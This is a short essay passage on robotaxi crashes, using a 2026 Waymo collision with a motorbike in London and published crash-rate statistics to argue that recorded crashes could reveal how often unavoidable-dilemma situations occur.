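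The public judged a later collision much less carefully. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London while trying to turn right out of a queue of traffic. According to James O'Malley (2026), in his newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, many people who saw a photograph online took it as conclusive proof that such cars are dangerous. A photograph cannot show how much time the car had or whether another manoeuvre would have been safer. Rules for unavoidable crashes also do not cover the most obvious question, which is whether the taxi should have started its turn.

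The growing record of robotaxi crashes could show how often dilemmas happen, which neither collision does. San Vicente (2026), in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents*, reports that the American insurers' road-safety institute found 68 per cent fewer crashes among Waymo's cars than among human drivers. *Waymo déclare que ses véhicules autonomes étaient impliqués dans des accidents* relays Waymo's own figures of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 440 million kilometres, or 841 avoided, which imply that about 185 still occurred. In 2016 Templeton asked researchers to find out how many crashes force a choice between victims, and the sensor recordings from those 185 would be a good place to start.
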